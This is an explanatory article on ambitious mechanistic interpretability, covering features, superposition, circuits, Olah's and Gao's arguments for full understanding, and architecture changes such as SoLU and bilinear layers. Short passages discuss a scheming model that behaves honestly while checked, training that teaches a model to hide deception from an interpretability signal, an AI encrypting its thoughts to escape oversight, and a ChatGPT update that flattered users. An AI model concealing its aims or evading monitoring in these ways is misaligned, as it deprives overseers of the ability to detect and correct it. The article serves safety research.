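# Ambitious mechanistic interpretability: can a whole neural network be understood?

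## Networks, features and circuits: the background

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability is a research programme that aims to reverse-engineer whole neural networks, so that people can follow everything the networks compute. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network produces its outputs through identifiable internal parts and steps. Much of this work looks at selected behaviours, while the ambitious version tries to explain the entire network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes the goal as being to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Nobody has done this for a language model of practical use, and researchers disagree about whether it is possible and whether making AI safe requires it.

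### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long calculation that takes a list of numbers as input. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers in the tables are called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and they stay fixed once it ends. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The most common nonlinear function in this literature is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

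Training sets the weights. To train a language model, developers feed in text, and at each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training loss measures the error, and is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. An automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Nothing in this process favours weights that a person could understand over tangled ones that reach the same loss.

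Designers typically choose a network's number of layers, the number of units in each, how the units connect, the activation functions, the loss and the learning algorithm before training (Kästner and Crook, 2024, *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*). The structure that performs the task emerges afterwards. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that such ignorance about one's own product is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

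*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is imperfect because somebody wrote the binary's source code, whereas a network never had any. Researchers disagree about whether a readable version of a network exists at all.

### The parts of a transformer

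Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In a small model it has hundreds of dimensions, in a large one it can have tens of thousands. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds something to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

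Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token can copy information from the stream of an earlier token, and it calculates where to copy from separately from what to copy. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position alone. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back into the stream. The entries of that longer list are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

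Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a head in an early layer can directly affect a much later layer, and a researcher can trace each contribution separately. But the stream is very crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues calculate, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

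The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't necessarily mean anything. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. In an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. For a while, this made neurons look like the natural unit to study.

### Three claims from 2020

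The programme took shape in *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who had spent thousands of hours examining single neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study tissue under a microscope, and made three claims, which they called speculative, about features, circuits and universality. They modelled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

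One claim is that features are the fundamental units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or, in a language model, being inside a quoted string. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest direction is a single neuron.

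The curve detectors of InceptionV1 were the leading example. When the team generated images to excite these neurons as strongly as possible, the images contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its activation gradually fell and the detector for the next angle became active. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and the result behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence about what the neurons mainly do, but it does not rule out a rare second use, and the team did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

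The general definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it admits arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because a protein-folding model may rely on chemistry nobody has worked out yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from neurons and attention heads, which are parts of the architecture that anyone can point to in the code. Features are hypotheses about which variables the model uses, so they need to be supported by evidence.

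Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window features at the top of its field of view with wheel features at the bottom. The researchers could read this from the weights once they knew what the connected features represented.

The meaning of "circuit" has changed in work on language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of the model's computational graph responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes may be whole attention heads, whole MLP blocks, neurons, or features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary). Researchers can learn from a circuit made of heads where a computation happens without learning what the heads pass to one another.

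To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it, which means setting its output to zero or to its average value, and see what changes. If a model stops closing quotation marks when a certain neuron's output is set to zero, that neuron is involved in closing them. Researchers also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the model still shows the behaviour.

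The replacement value affects the result. A part may never output zero in normal running, so setting its output to zero may do damage by giving later layers an unfamiliar input rather than by removing information. Using an average is less disruptive, but researchers must choose which texts to average over. In his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, considers averaging over all the pretraining text a slightly stronger test than averaging over examples of the task alone. The test is stronger because an average over task examples still carries whatever those examples have in common. Even a circuit that passes the stronger test may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model really computes.

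The last of the 2020 claims, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The authors had seen curve detectors in four families of vision network, but called this evidence "anecdotal". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) draws on Bereska and Gavves to distinguish a strong version of the claim, that all models converge on the same basic building blocks, from a weak one. In the weak version, what forms depends on the task, the data and the architecture, and models that share these end up with similar features.

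Even the weak version of universality is disputed. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on identical data for a small task, adding two numbers and taking the remainder, had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this and finds that the networks share an underlying geometric structure, which leaves universality possible but does not establish it. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive without universality, but would then have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these "stop changing every year".

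### Superposition

Many neurons respond to more than one feature, so listing a network's neurons does not give the ambitious programme a clear list of features to explain. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers found nothing that the three have in common. They call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. InceptionV1 also has the clean car detector described above, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

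The leading explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A small example shows how this can work. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions to hold them. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A network can store features by adding up the arrows of the active ones. It can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow, then applying a ReLU. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, which is the interference between them.

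| Active, at strength 1 | Raw readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the readout is perfect. When two are active, both come out at half their true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the readout is zero.

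Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each is active independently with probability p. The triangle's average squared error, summed over the features, is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give A and B an axis each, drop C, and always fill in C's average value, which gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. The triangle's error is more than twice as large if each feature is active half the time, but about 65 times smaller if each is active one time in a hundred. Rare features are seldom active together, and most features of language seem to be rare. Few tokens have anything to do with Martin Luther King, for example.

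*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, so their stored vectors are identical. If each colour uses at most two of the primaries, every point corresponds to only one colour. The stored vector then still contains the information needed to recover the colour, so the halved readouts in the table are a defect of the simple readout. For larger layers, the paper proves that with d dimensions and directions spread as evenly as possible, a readout of this kind correctly identifies any combination of active features as long as their number stays below the order of √d.

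None of this shows that training would find such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested that in very small networks, which had to squeeze a list of feature values through a narrower layer and recover it on the other side:

recovered values = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is an adjustable offset. The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

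The same network without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were. In a linear model, negative interference increases the loss as much as positive interference does, and this increase always outweighs the gain from representing an extra feature. When one feature is active at a time, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error. A slightly negative offset can push small positive interference below zero, so that the ReLU removes it as well. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reruns the model with equally important features and also identifies an intermediate regime, in which directions already overlap but some features are still not represented.

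These experiments show that superposition happens in at least some networks, and roughly why. The researchers found it very unclear how much carries over to real models, whose true features nobody knows in advance. If it does carry over, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and the first step is to recover the feature directions. There could be very many of them, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

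### One output, one behaviour, one model

People may mean different things by "understanding" a model, and much confusion about progress comes from mixing up these meanings.

The most modest aim is to explain one output, such as why an image model classified a photograph as it did. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that researchers could fool by sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple. A method that highlights the influential parts of the picture would point to the label, which is the right answer for that picture. But it would not explain why the model gives more weight to labels than to objects, and it would give little help in predicting the next mistake.

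Explaining a behaviour means giving a mechanism that covers a whole class of inputs. In CLIP, researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made it predictable that a written label could fool the model. In the best-known language-model example, the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this in 2022. It contains more than two dozen attention heads, but, as Gao points out, they did not try to explain the MLPs.

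The ambitious goal is to explain the whole model. Kästner and Crook call such explanations holistic and distinguish them from what the wider literature calls global methods. A plot of how a model's average output changes with one input variable is global because it describes the model over all its inputs, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model's parts work together. Gao states the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work" and admits that he has no watertight definition of full understanding.

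Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, one could break any statement about a model's behaviour down into statements about its circuits. Superposition makes this conjectured breakdown harder, because the same neurons and heads can serve many behaviours at once. Explaining a whole model is also a different kind of task from explaining how it picks "Mary", because one can no longer ignore the parts that play no role in that choice. One has to account for everything left over, like the small weights around the curve detectors, or show that it does nothing.

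## The case for aiming at full understanding

Explaining a single behaviour is much easier than explaining a whole network, so advocates of the ambitious programme have to say what only the larger goal would provide. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, gave an early answer in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He described what his team hoped to build once it could undo superposition, but warned that the ideas were "extremely speculative and uncertain".

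### Starting from the smallest parts

Olah's first argument is that researchers can easily fool themselves. Suppose a researcher expects an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector and looks for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe may succeed in a layer that only has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that this layer detects dog heads, when the model only builds that feature later. Working upwards from features and weights lets the researcher check whether the layer contains the detector.

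Olah hopes features and circuits will give interpretability a foundation on which researchers can build more convenient descriptions, so that they don't always have to think about models weight by weight. The foundation would serve the same purpose as axioms in mathematics or assembly instructions in programming, which people seldom work with directly but can go back to when they doubt a claim.

Superposition is an obstacle to full understanding because it hides what each weight connects. In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggested thinking of a network as a larger, sparser network folded on top of itself. He said he was "very worried about superposition" and more optimistic about the size of models. He thought researchers had several ideas for dealing with size but could hardly try them until they had the right units to work with.

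### Bringing order to millions of features

A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, too many for anyone to study one by one. Olah hopes that these features come in families. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are one such family, and the weights between them rotate with the angle of the curve. Someone who understands one detector and the rule for rotating it understands the rest. In language models, his team found neurons that fit the pattern "token X in language Y". If a model had such a feature for each of 1,000 words in 20 languages, that one pattern would describe all 20,000 features.

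The weights may also show which features belong together. In vision models with separate branches, similar features gather in the same branch. In InceptionV1, for example, one branch specialises in colour contrast and another in three-dimensional shape. Researchers then found much the same grouping in models without branches by looking at which features connect strongly to each other. But the grouping fades in later layers, and they didn't find it in language models. Olah attributes this to superposition, which works best when it overlaps unrelated features. He may be right, or language models may have less of this organisation. Researchers can't tell which until they can undo the superposition.

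Universality would reduce the work, because each feature that researchers identify in one model would help them understand the next. Olah also hopes to connect small mechanisms to the behaviour of whole models. His best example is the induction head, an attention head that searches the earlier text for the last time the current token appeared and copies what came next. Most of a transformer's induction heads form within a short stretch of training, causing a visible bump in the loss curve. Olah speculates that every such drop in loss might be a sign of some circuit forming. Induction heads show that a circuit can visibly affect the loss curve, but they are unusually important, and most circuits may have no visible effect.

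If all this organisation isn't enough, AI systems might do the analysis. Olah would accept that but prefers analysis that people can do themselves. Anyone who uses one AI system to audit another has to trust the auditor, and he suspects that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He suggests a possible compromise, with AI speeding up the research and people verifying the important parts.

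### Listing every feature

The purpose of all this, for Olah, is to support a kind of safety claim that testing cannot. In the talk he put it roughly like this:

for every situation the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X

Machine learning normally measures average performance on a sample of inputs. A model could pass every test and still do X in a situation that nobody tried, and there are far too many possible situations to try them all. But a model has a finite number of features. If researchers had a complete list, they could replace the claim about situations with a claim about the list:

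no feature on the list takes part in deliberately doing X

To check whether a network could produce some behavior X, researchers would go through its features, trace the circuits that each belongs to, and see whether any circuit produces X. Superposition hides the features, which is why Olah's team prioritized that problem.

The argument works only if the list of features is complete or very nearly so. A partial list can show that a dangerous feature exists but not that none does, because a dangerous feature may be among those missing. For example, a list with 99 per cent of ten million features leaves out 100,000.

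The missing features are also likely to be rare ones, which are the hardest to notice. Olah notes that many language models can identify him, although he guesses that text mentions him only once in a hundred million or a billion tokens. If a model has a feature for him, a researcher who samples a billion tokens would see it active between one and ten times. Leaving it out of a list of the model's features would barely change the result of any test that averages over ordinary text. A feature that matters only in some unusual situation could be even rarer, or never active in the sample.

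Existing lists of features are probably far from complete. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses a sparse autoencoder with 34 million directions that Anthropic trained on one of its models. Anthropic's researchers speculated that the model might have orders of magnitude more features. A longer list isn't necessarily better, though, because an autoencoder with enough directions could learn a separate one for each piece of training data, and the list would then merely repeat the data.

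According to the same essay, the strategy also assumes that the model represents everything it uses as features on the list, and that a person can tell what each one means. People might be unable to interpret a variable that counts the steps of some internal procedure, because it corresponds to nothing in the input or output and makes sense only to someone who already understands the procedure. Harmless features could also combine into something harmful, so researchers would have to check the circuits as well as the list. Someone would also have to define "deliberately". Olah called the idea vague and said it had a significant chance of not working.

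Others share the aim without relying on a list of features. Barez and colleagues say full understanding is necessary to rule out hidden failures and deception inside a model. An explanation of any form has to cover every input. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what would follow if researchers could explain a model on each of many small regions of data but had no single explanation that held everywhere. These local explanations would support Olah's claim only if the regions together covered every input the model could receive, including inputs unlike any in its training data.

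### Gao's argument

By late 2025, some researchers had moved to more pragmatic work. That December, Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can add print statements, which display some of the program's values as it runs, but each run reveals little and the resulting picture may be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can stop the program and inspect its variables, which often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when observing a model's behaviour isn't enough to tell which of two hypotheses is true. For example, a scheming model, one that hides its real aims from its developers, may behave just like an honest one while it is being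 checked.

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", and in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire suggests that better interpretability tools might have let them trace that impression to a cause. He wants developers to be able to find the part of a model responsible for a problem, link it to the training data behind it, and edit that part.

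The comparison shows why understanding would be useful, but it is a weaker argument for understanding everything. Programmers regularly fix bugs in programs they only partly understand. A debugger also displays variables that somebody has already named, whereas interpretability researchers have to discover the variables first.

Gao's other reason is that he expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current systems, and he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Developers who know why a safety method works, and not only that it works, can judge which changes to a model might break it. How much knowledge carries over will depend on universality. General principles about how networks compute might survive a change of architecture, but a detailed map of one model would probably be of little use.

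Gao doesn't worry much that full understanding has no agreed definition. AI capabilities advanced quickly although nobody could define general intelligence, because researchers had benchmarks to improve on. He thinks interpretability can have benchmarks too, such as replacing a feature's activations with the values an explanation predicts and checking whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

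Gao finds this somewhat reassuring, since a field that is nowhere near a perfect score doesn't yet need better tests. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show which one is closer to success, and the positive results so far all come from tests that Gao considers too weak. He also thinks researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one. To fix this, he wants the field to value rigour more.

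Gao would start with small models and work up to large ones. His team trains models in which most weights are zero and finds much simpler circuits in them, although randomly chosen neurons from these models are still far harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He thinks that with good metrics to improve on, researchers could reach an "interpretable GPT-1" (GPT-1 was OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018). They could then look for recurring patterns in it and use these to design more efficient methods for an interpretable GPT-2. A method that needs too much compute for frontier models could therefore still be essential, because researchers could learn from it what to look for. One commenter would start with even smaller models, first giving a complete account of one-layer models, then of two-layer and four-layer models.

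Both plans assume that larger models use many of the same mechanisms as smaller ones. If most of what makes a frontier model capable appears only at scale, the early steps will help much less with the later ones. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but defends the attempt because success would be very valuable. A critic replying to his essay calls complete human understanding unattainable.

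### A ceiling on partial methods

Gao remarks that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and a comment on his essay gives a reason. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. In interpretability, the signal might be a pattern of activations that usually accompanies deception. If developers penalise a model in training whenever the pattern appears, training may remove the deception, or it may change how the model represents deception so that the pattern no longer appears. Both reduce the penalty, so developers who look only at the signal can't tell which has happened.

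Developers can slow this down by keeping the signal out of training and using it only to choose between a few versions of a model, which gives the process far fewer chances to produce a model that hides its thoughts. The commenter still expects some pressure towards concealment. Another commenter thinks this understates the danger, because in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts so that nobody could oversee them.

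Ambitious interpretability should have a much higher ceiling, according to the original comment. Developers who understood what had gone wrong could correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal, and their understanding "may be more robust" even under the same pressure. This argument has some merit, because any information that a model uses must be somewhere in its activations or weights, and a complete explanation would include it. But if developers trained models against a tool that produced such explanations, training might favour models that the tool fails to explain completely, and the developers would then lose the protection that completeness gave them.

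The comment, combined with Olah and Gao's points, gives an argument with seven premises. Most are empirical, and future evidence could overturn them.

| Premise | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a finite set of tests does not rule out failure on other inputs | Logical | Nothing further, if the possible inputs are open-ended |
| Developers will optimise against the signals that partial methods provide | Empirical | What developers do under competitive pressure |
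| This optimisation teaches models to hide what the signal measures | Empirical | Experiments that vary the strength of the pressure |
| Full understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct causes | Empirical | Trials on models that somebody has fully explained, which for now must be very small |
| Capable networks have a complete description that people can follow | Empirical | Finding one, or showing that part of a network resists every simpler description |
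| Researchers can find it in time | Forecast | The pace of AI progress and of interpretability |
| The payoff justifies the effort even at poor odds | Value judgement | No experiment; it depends on what else the researchers could do |

Someone can accept that partial methods are limited and still reject the ambitious programme, because a limited method is better than one that is never completed. The commenter thinks most opponents disagree with the programme because they doubt it will produce results in time.

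### Reasons to expect success

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the "belief" that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand. It adds that researchers have already discovered many interpretable mechanisms in large models. These discoveries give the belief some support, but researchers tend to report the parts of a model they managed to explain, so the discoveries are weak evidence about the rest.

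Goodfire also points to structure that researchers have already found in models. Its team recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The models learned both structures without anyone specifying them, and people can understand both. Ho also expects progress from methods that find structure without human labels and improve with more computing power, as successful methods elsewhere in machine learning have done. He guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If so, the lack of a complete explanation so far is only weak evidence that none is possible.

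Advocates often compare their work with biology. Olah points out that neuroscientists would love to be able to record every neuron's activity, know the strength of every connection, and give a colleague an identical copy of the brain, as he can with a neural network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and concludes that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. But although people designed the architecture and the training procedure, training produced the weights that need explaining. Biology has also made enormous progress without a complete account of how even one human cell works. The comparison is therefore a good argument for trying to understand networks, but a weaker one for expecting to understand them completely.

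Olah claims only that reverse-engineering a network could be neither trivial nor impossible. He suspects that reverse-engineering any interesting network would be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. Ho is more confident. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he called himself "very biased" but thought it "very, very possible" to understand a large language model deeply. In his own essay, he is more careful and admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain.

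Time may be the harder constraint. Ho agrees with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with the growing intelligence of models. The commenter who made the ceiling argument would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, research can be promising even when its results look very limited, but it is also hard to say which disappointing result should persuade anyone to stop.

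## The case for changing the architecture

Most interpretability researchers try to build better tools for examining trained models. Some think they should start with the model's design instead, because it largely determines what any tool can reveal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues pointed out in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) that people who reverse-engineer neural networks can also design them. They suspected that many architectures could reach roughly the same performance while differing greatly in how hard they are to understand. If so, researchers should find the easier ones and persuade developers to use them.

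### What makes an ordinary network hard to read

Training rewards low loss, not interpretability, so designers who want interpretable weights have to prevent uninterpretable ones, or at least penalize them. Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because they are dense. In a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer, every neuron takes input from all 512 dimensions. Each MLP layer has just over a million input weights, almost none of them zero, so a researcher studying one neuron can't rule out any input in advance. The same weight can also contribute to many circuits, and differently to each, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. One response is to force most weights to zero during training, which produces a weight-sparse model.

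Another obstacle is the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives x₁ a weight of 1, but raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0. The weight alone therefore doesn't determine how x₁ affects the output. A layer of n ReLU neurons computes a different linear function for each combination of neurons that are on, and there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations.

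This makes circuits hard to trace through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for, so the circuits can be too large to analyse. Researchers therefore tend to run the model on text and study its activations, so they learn only about the inputs they tried. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to make a claim like Olah's about every situation a model could be in.

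### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by changing the function that MLP neurons apply. The usual function acts on each neuron separately. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The fraction, called a softmax, is each neuron's share of a total of 1. The exponentials give most of that total to the neurons with the largest values.

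| Input to four neurons | Output | Length of the vector, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 4 and 3.79 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 and 1 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 | 5.83 and 2.69 |

The first two inputs have the same length, but the one concentrated on a single neuron keeps 95 per cent of it, while the one spread over four neurons keeps a quarter. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost intact, and a feature spread over many neurons is much weakened.

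This worked, but models with SoLU performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more. The team then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a whole vector to a standard size, after the SoLU, and the loss disappeared. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary models within 5 per cent of their size.

The team ran a blind test to find out whether the neurons had become easier to interpret. For each of five model sizes, evaluators from the team judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. They looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron and had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose from about 35 per cent in the ordinary models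 to about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

The researchers could now understand parts of the model that they couldn't before, especially the first MLP layer. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron in a middle layer that responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. As one would expect, its output weights made further base64 text more likely and common English words less likely.

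The LayerNorm complicates this success. It gives the same output for a vector and a shrunken copy of that vector, so it can restore the faint signals that SoLU suppressed. The softmax's denominator cancels out, and the model behaves exactly as if each neuron had computed x·exp(x). Dividing by the denominator changes the activations that researchers look at before the LayerNorm, but not what the model does.

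One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", particularly before parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Among the weak activations, examples unrelated to left or right were much more common after the LayerNorm. The check was informal and he knew which examples came from where, but he thought the effect was too striking to be an accident. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably made some features clearer while hiding others, which might now be harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the clean neurons could believe that they understood the whole layer, which is more dangerous than a visible gap for a programme that depends on a complete list of features.

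The team later lost confidence in the test as well. In a note added after publication, they explained that a neuron can have one clear meaning when it activates strongly and several others when it activates weakly. The strongest activations are therefore a poor guide for designing a model, because the design may make only those activations easier to interpret.

### Bilinear layers

A different approach leaves superposition alone and removes the nonlinearity that makes weights hard to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed methods for analysing bilinear layers, which Lee Sharkey had proposed for this purpose a year earlier. Many current language models have MLPs that compute two linear functions of the input, pass one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two together. A bilinear layer skips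 the nonlinear function, so each hidden unit computes

(w·x)(v·x)

where w and v are lists of weights. With w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), this becomes

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

For the input (3, 2), the left side is 5 × 1 and the right side is 9 − 4, and both are 5. An expression like this is called a quadratic form. One can write it as a matrix that records how much each pair of inputs contributes:

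| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 |

The matrix is diagonal because the two x₁x₂ terms cancel, and so each input contributes separately. Most matrices aren't diagonal, but for any quadratic form there is a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, along which the contributions do separate. If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), for example, the unit computes x₁x₂, which one can rewrite as

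x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

One eigenvector points along x₁ + x₂ and has a positive eigenvalue, and the other points along x₁ − x₂ and has a negative eigenvalue. If only x₁ is active, at strength 1, their contributions cancel. If both inputs are active at strength 1, the first eigenvector contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so the unit works as an AND gate.

The same method works for a whole layer. A researcher chooses an output direction, such as the one that makes an image classifier answer "5", and adds up the matrices of all the hidden units, weighted by how much each contributes to that direction. The layer's output in that direction is then exactly

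λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + … + λ_d(e_d·x)²

where the e's are the eigenvectors and each λ, an eigenvalue, gives the size and sign of a term. This holds for every possible input, and finding it requires no data. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the researcher can drop the other terms and lose little.

In classifiers of handwritten digits, few eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. When Pearce and colleagues kept only a handful of eigenvectors per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01 per cent. They could also tell from the weights when a model had overfitted, because its eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image. They used these eigenvectors to construct a pattern that made the model misclassify digits, without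 having to run the model.

They then took up an existing challenge to work out the secret rule a network used to sort digits. The rule was whether an image resembled one particular "1" or its photographic negative. An earlier team had solved this using several methods, knowledge of the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same rule, a single eigenvector showed the "1". The researchers didn't solve the challenge as set, because their method can't be applied to the original network, but the result is evidence that changing the architecture can make a problem easier.

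In language models, the method recovers less. Pearce and colleagues describe a circuit in a six-layer model trained on children's stories that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The circuit has one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one, and it works much like the AND gate above. A word such as "bad" or a negation has little effect alone, but together they make a positive word more likely. The two main eigenvectors reproduced the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, and the researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

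In the three language models tested, the largest with 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features when they were active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56 per cent of the variation. The correlation also depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder that supplied the features. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the usual measures of the autoencoder's quality.

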